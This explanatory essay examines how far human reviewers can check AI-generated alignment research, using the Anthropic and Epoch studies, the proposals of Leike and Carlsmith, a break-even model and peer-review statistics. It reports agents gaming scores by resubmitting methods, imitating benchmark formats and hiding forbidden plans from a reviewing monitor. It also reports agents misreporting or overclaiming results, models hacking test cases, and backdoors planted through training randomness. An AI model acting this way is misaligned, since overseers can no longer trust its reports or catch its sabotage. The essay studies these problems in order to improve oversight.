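# Enlarging human review capacity for AI-generated alignment research

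## What does AI-generated alignment research look like, and why must people check it?

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and how to tell whether they do. A typical project might look for a training method that makes a language model less likely to deceive its users, or for a test that detects when it does. AI systems now do a growing part of this work, mostly as agents. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can search the web, write and run code, and act on the results for hours without a person typing each instruction.

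AI agents do varying amounts of the research. Sometimes a researcher specifies the experiment, such as training a model on certain data and measuring how often it lies, and the agent writes the code, runs it and tabulates the results. In other cases the researcher sets only the goal, usually a score to raise, and the agent chooses the method. An agent can also do the whole job, from proposing the question to writing the paper. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week trial of this last arrangement, in which 35 laboratories supplied hardware, budgets and research topics. The 936 agents wrote 936 studies, reviewed one another's work and founded a journal. Most of the experiments trained or probed language models, as does much alignment research. According to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026), the research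 was rigorous, but the agents still needed human guidance.

That is about 78 studies a week, and anyone who wants to build on them has to find out which ones are correct. A wrong answer in alignment can do harm, because a developer who trusts a flawed method for removing deception may release a model that still deceives. The usefulness threshold, the lowest level of AI capability at which AI-generated alignment research is worth having, therefore depends on how well people can check the research as well as on the AI.

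### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Some of this work is far easier to check than the rest. A task is crisp if it has clear success criteria that experts agree on. The standard example is proving a stated theorem. An example from alignment is reducing how often a particular small model agrees with a user's false belief, on a fixed set of test questions, without making it worse at mathematics.

A fuzzy task has no such criteria. Suppose a developer's current model has told no lies in a thousand tests, and someone must decide what this implies about next year's model, which will be more capable and may recognise when it is being tested. Experts could read the same transcripts and reasonably disagree, and no existing marking scheme would show who is right.

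A benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers) can settle the first task, because the goal is the score itself. In the second, the score is one piece of evidence, and people disagree about what it shows. Adding another benchmark doesn't resolve the disagreement, because someone still has to argue that the new test resembles the future model's circumstances. Observing the new model in use would resolve it, but by then a wrong answer may have done harm.

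A task can be partly crisp and partly fuzzy. "Make the model less sycophantic" becomes crisp only once someone has chosen the test questions, and judging whether those questions capture sycophancy is fuzzy.

In two studies published in 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agents worked to raise a numerical score. In the earlier one, *Automated weak-to-strong researcher*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues had agents look for better ways to train a strong model on labels from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The usual score is the share of the gap recovered between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. If the weak model answers 60% of questions correctly, and the strong model reaches 80% when trained on correct answers and 75% when trained on the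 weak model's labels, the method has recovered three quarters of the gap. The experimenters can calculate this score because they have the correct answers, but progress on the real problem is harder to measure because nobody has the correct answers for tasks beyond human ability.

### Anthropic's August 2026 study

The later study covered more ground. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked whether agents could find training methods that cure models of ten known failures:

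- sycophancy: giving way to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth
- jailbreaks: complying with a harmful request that comes in an adversarial wrapping
- prompt injection: obeying an instruction hidden in the data or tool output that the model is processing
- power seeking: covertly acquiring resources, or doing harm, for an advantage the model does not need
- deception: stating, under pressure, something the model privately knows to be false
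- hallucination: making claims that a given source does not support
- social bias: letting a person's demographic group drive what the model writes
- privacy violation: revealing or acting on personal information where the model should not
- reward hacking: exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants
- concealing uncertainty: answering confidently without signalling what the model does not know

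For each failure, Chen and colleagues picked a small model of 2 to 7 billion parameters with plenty of room to improve. Four agents surveyed the literature, then five more, running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and a shared leaderboard, chose a method, wrote a short paper describing it and submitted the code.

The agents could write code that trained the model with any technique, on data they built or took from permitted sources, as long as it ran within about 30 minutes on one processor. They could not use benchmark data in any form, generate data with a larger model, or train the model to copy a frontier model or the agent itself. They did not control the benchmarks or the scoring.

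Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. The score on one benchmark was the fraction of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the untrained model's score and a perfect score is 1, so a model that rises from 0.40 to 0.70 has closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. This penalizes uneven improvement. A method that closes 0.8 of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.53. A method also failed outright if the trained model did significantly worse on any of three tests of general ability, which covered academic knowledge, mathematics and instruction following.

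A method could still score well by fitting the particular benchmarks, so Chen and colleagues held out one more benchmark for each failure and never told the agents about it. They also ran Petri, an auditing program in which one language model invents scenarios to provoke the failure and grades the resulting conversation.

For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains held when the team applied the methods it had selected to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The Petri audits showed improvement on almost every failure and conversation length. Using varied benchmarks seems to have mattered, since agents that worked on only one benchmark found nothing that generalized.

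The agents' methods varied less than the benchmarks did. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach already in the literature. However, a language model rated the winning methods for sycophancy and power seeking as slightly more novel than the human ideas for the same failures.

Those human ideas came from 28 researchers who had at least a year of experience in technical AI safety (2.5 years on average) and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours each and produced 30 ideas, which covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run, and the researchers earned $150 an hour. In 30 runs that started from a human idea, the agents did about as well as in 30 runs without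 one.

This comparison favours the agents. The researchers got one attempt and no feedback, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability tests and scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. Chen and colleagues decline to call the comparison direct, but they read it as support for a division of labour in which people build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine what the agents find.

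In the experiment closest to real use, a weaker model worked on a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, using only about 2,400 training examples. The released model scored 72%. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising for that same audit, and failures outside the ten did not count.

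The study reports several limitations. Its results may not extend to open-ended research that no benchmark or auditing tool can measure. The benchmarks are only proxies for how a model behaves in deployment, and nobody tested whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. The 28 researchers may not represent the strongest in the field. A failure nobody has yet described has no benchmark, so the agents would have nothing to work on.

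### Who checked what

In the version on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". The paper narrows the claims by dropping "reliably" from the title, adding "well-characterized", and referring to benchmarks or evaluations fixed in advance. Its wording is more accurate, because people and language models influenced the verdict at several points.

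| Question | Who or what checked | How |
|---|---|---|
| Does the benchmark measure the failure? | People | Read about 25 test items and 25 model responses for each benchmark |
| Does the code obey the rules? | Claude Opus 4.8 | Read the code before each run |
| Does the agent's paper match its code? | A second AI monitor | Compared the two |
| Did the failure become rarer? | An evaluation program, with a language model as grader on some benchmarks | Scored the trained model |
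| Did general ability survive? | The evaluation program | Compared results on three tests with the untrained model's |
| Does the cure hold in open conversation? | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Acted as both auditor and grader in Petri |
| Did the agent cheat? | An AI monitor, then Claude Opus 4.8 | Scanned the record of each attempt and reviewed the suspicious ones in full |

People built the tests and had little choice but to let machines do most of the marking, because the agents produced 1,601 methods, far more than anyone could inspect by rerunning them. The agents' short papers, which the system froze before any results came in, are meant to let a person follow a method and perhaps verify it later.

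The monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope that noise would raise its score. Ten involved training data built to imitate a benchmark's format, and in eight the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the model reviewing it (these groups overlap). Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues note that the agents were not trying hard to evade it.

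The ability tests show why someone should still read the details. Instruction-following scores fell for the reported method on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, yet every one of those methods passed. With 200 test items, the check could detect only drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the check rules out a collapse in ability but does not certify that ability is unchanged. Although the experiment has clear measurements, whether less deception justifies losing ten points of instruction following is a judgment call.

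They chose measurable failures partly for safety. They cite Aleksandr Bowkis and co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute, who argue that an automated researcher's errors on hard-to-supervise tasks can go unnoticed because human judgement is flawed.

### How models do on research without a ready-made score

Most research does not come with a program that can evaluate it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on its own work, which is of this kind. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a first round in which six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria Epoch would use to judge an employee's work. Epoch would still have rejected or sent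 back the work on every task.

Newer models did better in November, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre. Graded by hand, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. That 17-point gap is a good reason not to infer research ability from benchmark scores.

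In the research tasks, models had weaknesses that a score can easily miss. They reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempt and had trouble identifying the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a problem for having models grade their own work.

GPT-6 Astra made such a mistake in the October round. While running a pilot experiment on other language models, it set their output limit too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. Its paper then presented those empty runs as a key finding about what the models could do. Although the count was right, Hong and colleagues saw from the set-up that the conclusion was wrong. An alignment paper could go wrong in the same way, for instance by reporting that a model never deceives when the test had cut off its answers.

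Agents also overclaimed in another Epoch test, which asked them to discover a machine-learning technique as good as one in a recent human paper they had not seen. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, reported that the best attempts achieved 15% of the human paper's gains after using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Their subtitle is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". Although Epoch's tasks are not alignment research, much of alignment researchers' work also involves planning experiments on language models and interpreting the results, so agents are likely to make the same mistakes there.

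### Five ways to increase human checking

Training programmes could prepare more people to review alignment work. Developers could publish AI-generated research openly, so that outsiders can read it and object. Anyone who relies on the research could pay a bounty for each serious error found in it. Funders, journals and developers could insist on reproducible work, with the code, data or formal proof needed to confirm a result. Reviewers could also get better tools, including AI systems that rerun experiments and flag steps that deserve a closer look.

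## How does checking set the capability level at which AI work becomes useful?

If people catch more of the errors in AI research, they can use a less reliable AI researcher. The minimum reliability they need depends on how valuable a sound result is, how much harm a flawed one does and how much effort each check takes. The idea of such a threshold comes from Jan Leike and Joe Carlsmith, who have both written about automating alignment research and see evaluation as a main limit on it.

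### Leike's minimal alignment researcher

In 2022 Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, argued that people do not have to solve the whole alignment problem themselves. They could build an AI system just capable and trustworthy enough to make faster progress on alignment than they can, and use its research to align more capable successors. Leike called this a minimal viable product, the software industry's term for the simplest product that does its job. The system could do this work without internet access, long-term memory or much knowledge of biology and physics.

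In OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu expected researchers to spend more and more of their effort reviewing AI research instead of producing their own. This plan saves labour only if research is easier to review than to produce, a claim Leike defended most fully in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022).

Much of his evidence comes from everyday life. Football spectators can see which team is winning even though they couldn't play at that level, and shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build. He also cites NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, where he estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and its four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Even so, separate committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper.

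The NeurIPS figure is weaker support than it looks. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them, mostly by rejecting the same ones. Committees can also agree on a paper because neither noticed its flaw.

Leike himself gave several exceptions. Buyers of nutritional supplements cannot test them without a laboratory, so many poor products are sold. In alignment, a malicious AI system could plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off) by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know the trick would miss it. If code might contain sabotage, people can't safely run it to test it, and rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding the flaw. Leike's answer was to discard whatever people cannot rigorously evaluate. This is safe, but it also discards sound work that is hard to check.

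He also argued that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, the situation would be just as bad for human research. A person who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, and every developer would have to find the solution independently.

Leike was still optimistic in January 2026. His update, *Alignment is not solved*, is subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable", although he lists earlier models that hacked their test cases or often lied.

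### Carlsmith on evaluation

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith developed the proposal in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). His standard is an AI system that safely performs every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Carlsmith thinks that if people ever lose control of AI, someone will probably have had a system with that ability for at least some time beforehand. He worries mainly that its owners will fail to get good research out of it.

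Developers can fail because they can't tell good research from bad, which leaves them with nothing to train the system towards and no way to improve it by trial and error. The system might play to its reviewers' biases or cheat on the test, or the reviewers might not know how to judge its work.

Carlsmith also replies to Leike's argument about human research by distinguishing two kinds of evaluation. Output-focused evaluation of a string theory textbook means reading it and trying to follow the physics, while process-focused evaluation means looking at who wrote it and how it was reviewed. Reviewers of a colleague's paper usually do both, since they have good reason to believe the colleague was trying to get it right. They have less evidence of this kind about an AI system, so they need to examine its output more closely. Human researchers may therefore be able to recognise a human solution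 without being able to recognise an AI one.

How hard it is to check AI work depends on the kind of work. Carlsmith distinguishes research that tries to improve a metric, research that resembles normal science, and conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. Improving a metric is a crisp task, and most conceptual research is fuzzy. Much alignment research falls in between, because its experiments need interpretation but further experiments can test that interpretation. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating this empirical work because people have a good record of evaluating such science. Their record is much weaker in philosophy and forecasting, and parts of alignment resemble those fields, such as arguing that an untested system will be safe.

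He therefore suggests automating the empirical research first and using it to improve evaluation of the rest. For example, developers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI system's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the system to reproduce them. If some methods let people reach correct answers that they could not have judged alone, those methods might also help with conceptual alignment work. But nobody can score conceptual work against a known answer, so developers would still have to assume that the methods carry over.

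### A range that may be narrow

A useful system must also be safe enough to use. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot", a range of capability in which AI systems can greatly improve safety but cannot yet disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. This range may not exist. OpenAI warned in 2022 that the least capable models able to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned. AI may also advance through the range too fast for anyone to benefit. Even if people have enough time, they may be unable to get useful work from the systems because they cannot evaluate that work.

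Carlsmith points out that stronger precautions can raise the top of the capability range in which AI systems are helpful but not yet able to take over. Better checking can also widen this range, by lowering the capability level at which systems become useful. That gives people more time with such systems.

A commenter on the essay objected that capability is not a single quantity, but accepted treating it as one in a toy model. Carlsmith agreed that the picture leaves out such complications. The simplification matters here because a system can write excellent code and still misjudge the results of its experiment, so each kind of task has its own capability level at which AI work becomes useful.

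### Break-even soundness

A simple calculation shows how checking affects the threshold. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate of real values. It uses six quantities:

- p: the share of AI outputs that are sound
- d: the detection rate, the share of seriously flawed outputs that reviewers catch
- f: the false-rejection rate, the share of sound outputs that reviewers wrongly turn down
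- V: the value of a sound output that reviewers accept
- L: the loss from a flawed output that reviewers accept
- c: the cost of reviewing one output, including the research its reviewers would otherwise have done

Reviewers accept a share p(1 − f) of all outputs correctly, and each of these is worth V. They accept a share (1 − p)(1 − d) by mistake, and each of these costs L. They pay c every time, whatever they decide. So on average:

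net value per output = p(1 − f)V − (1 − p)(1 − d)L − c

Setting this to zero and solving for p gives break-even soundness, the smallest share of sound outputs at which reviewing and using the research does more good than harm:

p* = ((1 − d)L + c) / ((1 − f)V + (1 − d)L)

The closest published work is *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026), an economic analysis of readers who have too little time to check everything. Its formula for imperfect checking is the same as the one here, except that it leaves out false rejections.

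Suppose a sound accepted result adds 10 units of value, a flawed accepted result subtracts 20, and each review subtracts 1. Suppose also that reviewers wrongly reject 10% of sound work. The table shows how break-even soundness varies with the reviewing arrangement.

| Arrangement | Detection rate | Review cost | Break-even soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.50 | 1 | 0.58 |
| One reviewer at half the cost | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
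| One reviewer who catches more | 0.80 | 1 | 0.38 |
| Three independent reviewers | 0.875 | 3 | 0.48 |
| Three reviewers with a shared blind spot | 0.68 | 3 | 0.61 |

With one ordinary reviewer, 58% of the outputs have to be sound before the research is worth using. Halving the cost of review barely lowers that threshold, because review accounts for only 1 of the 11 in the fraction's numerator, and missed flaws account for the other 10. Raising the detection rate to 0.8 cuts the losses from missed flaws from 10 to 4, and the research can then be worth using even if fewer than half of the outputs are sound.

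If three independent reviewers each have a 0.5 chance of detecting a given flaw, all three would miss it one time in eight. Using three reviewers lowers break-even soundness to 0.48, even though review costs three times as much. Adding a fourth would raise it to 0.51, because the extra reviewer costs more than the few additional flaws caught are worth.

Real reviewers are rarely independent. Suppose 30% of serious flaws lie in a shared blind spot, where all the reviewers miss them, perhaps because they had the same training. If each reviewer still catches half of all flaws, they must catch about 71% of the flaws outside the blind spot. Three reviewers together catch nearly all of those, which is 68% of the total. Break-even soundness rises to 61%, so three reviewers are worse than one. Adding more reviewers cannot raise the detection rate above 70%, and even if their time were free, break-even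 soundness would still be 40%.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) analyses the same problem for AI checkers, including repeated runs of one model and groups of models that share blind spots. It warns that a checker can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the errors that a particular AI system tends to make. Measuring the detection rate therefore requires testing reviewers on that system's own mistakes, because planted errors or another system's mistakes could give too high a figure.

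The table holds the false-rejection rate at 0.1, which makes larger panels look better than they are. How a panel combines its members' opinions can matter as much as its size. If any one of three independent reviewers can veto an output, the panel wrongly rejects 27% of sound work, and break-even soundness is 0.56, barely better than with one reviewer. Under a majority vote, false rejections fall to about 3%, but the panel catches only half of the flaws, the same as a single reviewer, and break-even soundness is 0.66.

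The loss L depends on how people use the research. Carlsmith notes that a developer can retry an ordinary training run ruined by an AI's mistake, but may not get a second chance if there is a critical flaw in the argument that a dangerous system is safe. With L at 200 instead of 20, break-even soundness is 0.93 if reviewers catch half of the flaws, 0.84 if they catch 80%, and 0.27 if they catch 99%. An AI-written paper that is good enough to suggest a next experiment can therefore still be far too unreliable to justify releasing a model.

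### When not checking looks better

People can also use research without checking it. In Kuhle's analysis, readers ignore papers by authors who are rarely right, check papers by moderately reliable authors, and trust papers by the most reliable authors without reading them. Using work unchecked is better than ignoring it when the share of sound outputs exceeds L/(V + L), which is 0.67 in the example.

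With one ordinary reviewer, checking is the best choice when between 58% and 82% of outputs are sound. Above 82%, the time spent on review and the good work rejected outweigh the benefit. Raising the detection rate to 0.8 widens the range to between 38% and 88%. A reviewer who cannot tell good work from bad, and rejects 10% of both, does harm, because 70% of outputs must then be sound to break even. That is a higher share than if people used everything unread.

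When mistakes do serious harm, skipping review is the best choice only if nearly all outputs are sound. With L at 200 and the ordinary reviewer, more than 98% of them must be. People also need to know how reliable the AI system is, and if they stop checking, they may not notice when a new version is worse.

### What volume changes

Review programmes have overheads, such as recruitment and software. If these come to 100 units and are spread over 50 reviews, they add 2 units to the cost of each, and the AI research has to be 68% sound to break even with one ordinary reviewer. That is slightly worse than using it all unread. The break-even level drops to 63% with 100 reviews and approaches 58% with more, but never falls below that, because adding reviews reduces only the overhead per review.

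The number of reviews matters more once the research is worth reviewing. If 70% of outputs are sound, each review by the ordinary reviewer gains 2.3 units before overheads. After overheads, a hundred reviews gain 130 units and a thousand gain 2,200.

However, the cost of a review may not stay the same as AI produces more research. Kuhle models this cost as the price of scarce attention, which rises as more papers compete for it. As the cost of writing approaches zero, so does the share of papers that anyone checks. In this model, doubling the total attention available has the same effect as halving the attention each check takes. Either change can maintain the share of papers checked only if it continues as fast as the cost of writing falls. Because the main results assume that a check always finds the error, they do not show the gain from making reviewers more accurate.

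Reviewers could instead examine each output less thoroughly. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, model what happens when an AI-written document grows but the number of claims a reviewer can check does not. A pass is then weaker evidence that the whole document is sound, especially when errors are sparse. For instance, a reviewer who checks five claims at random in a document with ten, one of which is wrong, has a 50% chance of checking the wrong one. If the document has a hundred claims and one is wrong, the chance is 5%. At that detection rate, break-even soundness would be 0.71. Their model also gives the minimum number of checks needed to keep a pass reliable to a chosen degree.

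A large increase in easily produced research might even reduce the number of reviewers. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) models journal editors who use a paper's scope to help identify strong researchers. When papers become easier to produce, weaker researchers can imitate strong ones more easily. Reviewers then spend more of their time on weak work, find it less worthwhile and volunteer less. This result concerns unpaid reviewers, so it applies poorly to a developer whose paid staff check its own agents, but it could apply to outsiders who read openly published AI research in their spare time. The decline does not occur in the model if editors can observe quality directly, which suggests that the problem is smaller for crisp tasks.

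### From soundness to capability

Break-even soundness is how reliable AI research has to be to be useful. Finding how capable an AI system must be to reach that level also requires measuring, for each kind of task, how the share of sound outputs rises with capability.

The value of better checking depends on how quickly the share of sound outputs rises between generations of models. If the share rose by 10 percentage points per generation, better checking that lowered break-even soundness from 58% to 38% would make AI research worth having two generations sooner. If the share instead jumped from 30% to 90% in one generation, the same improvement would make no difference, because the old models would fall short of both thresholds and the new ones would exceed both.

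The existing studies do not provide this curve. Anthropic's study of ten alignment failures measured how far the agents' best methods raised benchmark scores, not how the share of sound research changed as the agents became more capable. Epoch AI compared successive models on its own work, but it used only a handful of tasks and judged the results by the standard it expects of an employee, which is stricter than requiring work to be free of serious flaws.

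Researchers could estimate the curve for crisp tasks by giving the same problems to several generations of models and having experts examine every output in depth. For fuzzy tasks, the experts might disagree about which outputs were sound, so the best available figure would be the share of outputs that a careful panel accepts, and the panel could have blind spots.

The detection rate may also change with capability. *Variation in Verification* (2025) had AI verifiers judge answers from models of varying ability. Weak models' wrong answers were easy to reject because they contained surface-level errors, such as self-contradictions. Stronger models made fewer such errors, and the verifiers caught a smaller share of their wrong answers. The verifiers also accepted nearly all of the strong models' correct answers, but this helps only a little. In the worked example, eliminating all false rejections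 lowers break-even soundness only from 0.58 to 0.55.

Some evidence from difficult mathematics supports Leike's view. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked their own solutions step by step, and human annotators supplied the correct verdicts. All three models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. A checker that approved every step would only have matched the share written correctly, so these models detected some of their own errors. But right and wrong are unusually clear in mathematics, and the result does not show whether errors become harder to detect as models improve.

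Both studies used AI checkers, and human reviewers might fare differently. Deliberate sabotage would make their job even harder. Carlsmith compares the problem to reviewing an employee's code, where a process that catches innocent mistakes may miss bugs the employee is trying to hide.

A more capable AI system can be less useful if the rate at which reviewers detect flaws falls quickly enough as capability rises. Suppose 45% of one model's outputs are sound and reviewers catch 80% of the flawed ones. With the values used above, each output is worth 0.85 units on average. Its successor produces sound work 55% of the time, but its errors are subtler and reviewers catch only half of them, so each output loses 0.55 units on average.

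## How much can human reviewers check today?

Large machine-learning conferences have so far found enough reviewers, mostly by asking authors to review. Alignment has far fewer experts, and an AI agent's paper has no human author who can review others in return. On current numbers, alignment researchers could carefully check between 1,000 and 4,000 papers a year, about as many as a thousand agents could write.

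### Submissions and reviewers

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, or AAAI (2026), received nearly 29,000 papers for the main track of its January 2026 conference. After it removed those that broke its rules, about 23,000 remained, nearly twice as many as it had reviewed the year before. Its programme committee grew even faster, nearly tripling to more than 28,000 people. However, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), who supplied each paper with an extra AI-written review, warn in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that growth like this means more papers per reviewer, tighter deadlines and potentially less experienced recruits.

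Other conferences have also roughly kept up in headcount. NeurIPS had 1,678 submissions and 1,474 reviewers in 2014, according to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021). For 2021, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report 9,122 submissions and more than 8,000 reviewers, which is the same ratio of about 1.1 papers per reviewer. ICML, another large conference, had over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers in 2026, as Dudík (2026) notes in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, or about 1.4 papers each. (Every paper needs several reviews, so the workload per person is three or four times higher.)

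Conferences have authors review one another's papers, but this system is already under strain. About a fifth of the submissions to ICLR 2026 had no author who qualified as a reviewer, according to Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026) in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*. They estimate that reviewing the 30,709 submissions to NeurIPS 2026 took 184,000 hours, or 92 working years. In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026), they estimate that the first round of reviewing for ICLR 2027 took 188 working years. By early November, ICLR 2027 had collected 125,048 reviews of 40,458 papers.

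Unreviewed work is piling up too. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that the September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. On October 1 arXiv limited how often anyone can submit, as a stopgap while it improves its moderation. The initial limit is two papers a month, but the blogger telescoper (2026) points out that it applies only to the person submitting, so members of a large collaboration can take turns.

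Submissions to the preprint server still reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). But October is a day longer than September, and the daily rate rose by only about 1%. One month of data is too little to tell whether the author cap is working.

Some journals have started rejecting papers unread. In *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (2026), the computational biologist Turner reproduces a letter from a journal that declined to consider a paper because submissions had outgrown its reviewing capacity. Turner had reviewed 13 manuscripts for another journal in six months and was refusing more review requests than ever.

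Many journals handle submissions through ScholarOne, which received 3.86 million in 2025, according to *The Pressure Point* (Hansen, 2026). Submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were 33% higher than in the same quarter of 2025. Editors now reject 2.49 papers without review for each one they accept, up from 1.69 in 2022. The increase may reflect weaker papers as much as a shortage of reviewers. The company that published these figures also sells the software.

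### A capacity estimate for alignment

The number of papers a field can check in a year depends on five quantities:

papers checked = (researchers × share of time × hours worked) / (hours per review × reviews per paper)

If 1,000 researchers each spend 10% of an 1,800-hour work year on reviewing, they provide 180,000 hours. If a careful review takes 20 hours and each paper needs three reviews, they can check 3,000 papers a year. These assumptions are round numbers, and better figures are available for some of them.

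About 600 full-time-equivalent researchers worked on technical AI safety in 2025, across 67 organisations. This estimate is based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, with some guesswork for each organisation. If the field kept growing at its previous rate of about 21% a year, it would have about 730 in 2026. The true figure could be 50% to 100% higher, because later revisions have tended to raise the counts for earlier years. Technical AI safety is also a slightly wider category than alignment research.

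*The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), a survey of researchers in a neighbouring field, estimates that each writes 25 to 32 reviews a year. At two to three hours a review, that takes 50 to 96 hours, or about 3% to 5% of an 1,800-hour working year. Spending 10% of their time on reviews would be a substantial increase.

**Hours per review.** The two estimates for NeurIPS and ICLR use two and three hours per review, and Leike's figure of 12 hours for four reviews also works out to three. These are rough guesses about conference reviewing, which mostly means reading the paper. *Position* (2025), which argues for a conference track devoted to refutations, describes the reviewers as unpaid volunteers or conscripts who have at most several weeks. Someone who also reads the code, reruns an experiment and looks through the model's transcripts needs much longer. Twenty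 hours is a guess for that kind of review, and the result depends heavily on it.

The table shows the result under different assumptions, all with an 1,800-hour year and three reviews per paper.

| Scenario | Researchers | Share of time | Hours per review | Papers per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round numbers | 1,000 | 10% | 20 | 3,000 |
| Estimated size of the field | 730 | 10% | 20 | 2,190 |
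| Same, with a more usual share of time | 730 | 5% | 20 | 1,095 |
| Twice the estimated size | 1,460 | 10% | 20 | 4,380 |
| Quick conference-style reviews | 730 | 5% | 3 | 7,300 |
| Everyone reviews full-time | 730 | 100% | 20 | 21,900 |

Human-written papers could already use up this capacity. A language model classified 999 of the papers accepted at ICLR and ICML in 2026 as AI safety, based on their titles and abstracts. These conferences accept 20% to 30% of submissions, so if safety papers are accepted at the same rate, between 3,300 and 5,000 were submitted, counting some twice because they were resubmitted. If 730 researchers each spent 10% of their time on review, they could not carefully check that many.

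The 936 agents in Maier's trial wrote about 78 studies a week, which would be roughly 4,000 a year. Checking those at 60 hours each would take 243,000 hours, nearly twice what the 730 researchers would provide. If about 5,000 agents worked at the same pace, every researcher in the field would have to stop doing research and review full-time.

People don't need to check everything agents produce. The 1,601 methods in Anthropic's August study cost at most about $10,000 in agent time. Reviewing them all at 60 hours each would take 96,000 hours, or 53 years of full-time work for one person. But benchmarks had already ranked the methods, so reviewing only the top-ranked method for each of the ten failures would take 600 hours.

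Fuzzy tasks have no such ranking, so people would need another way to choose what to read. In Arbuzov and colleagues' proposal for conferences, researchers first rank short summaries and then fully review only the leading papers. In simulation, this picks better papers using a little over half of today's expert hours, although it assumes that ranking a summary is as informative as a full review is now. An unsound paper can have an excellent summary, so the proposal relies on either an initial AI check or the full reviews to catch errors. Choosing alignment papers this way would save time on dull ones, but a persuasive paper with a hidden flaw would probably make the shortlist.

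### How far reviewers agree

The estimate counts a paper as checked once three people have reviewed it, but three others might reach a different verdict. NeurIPS has twice tested whether they would.

In 2014 the NeurIPS programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about 10% of submissions to two independent committees. They split the reviewers between the committees at random and assigned each paper at least three reviewers from each. The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26%, compared with the 37.5% disagreement expected by chance. The first committee accepted 43 papers, and the second accepted only 22 of those.

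Cortes and Lawrence also separated each score into three parts: a quality that all reviewers perceived, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. After they removed leniency, about half of the remaining variation was personal opinion. Seven years later, the accepted papers' scores had no detectable relation to their citation counts, but among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, lower scores went with fewer citations. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the process identified poor papers well but was poor at identifying good ones. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who mainly needs to screen out bad work, but citations measure influence, and a flawed paper can be influential.

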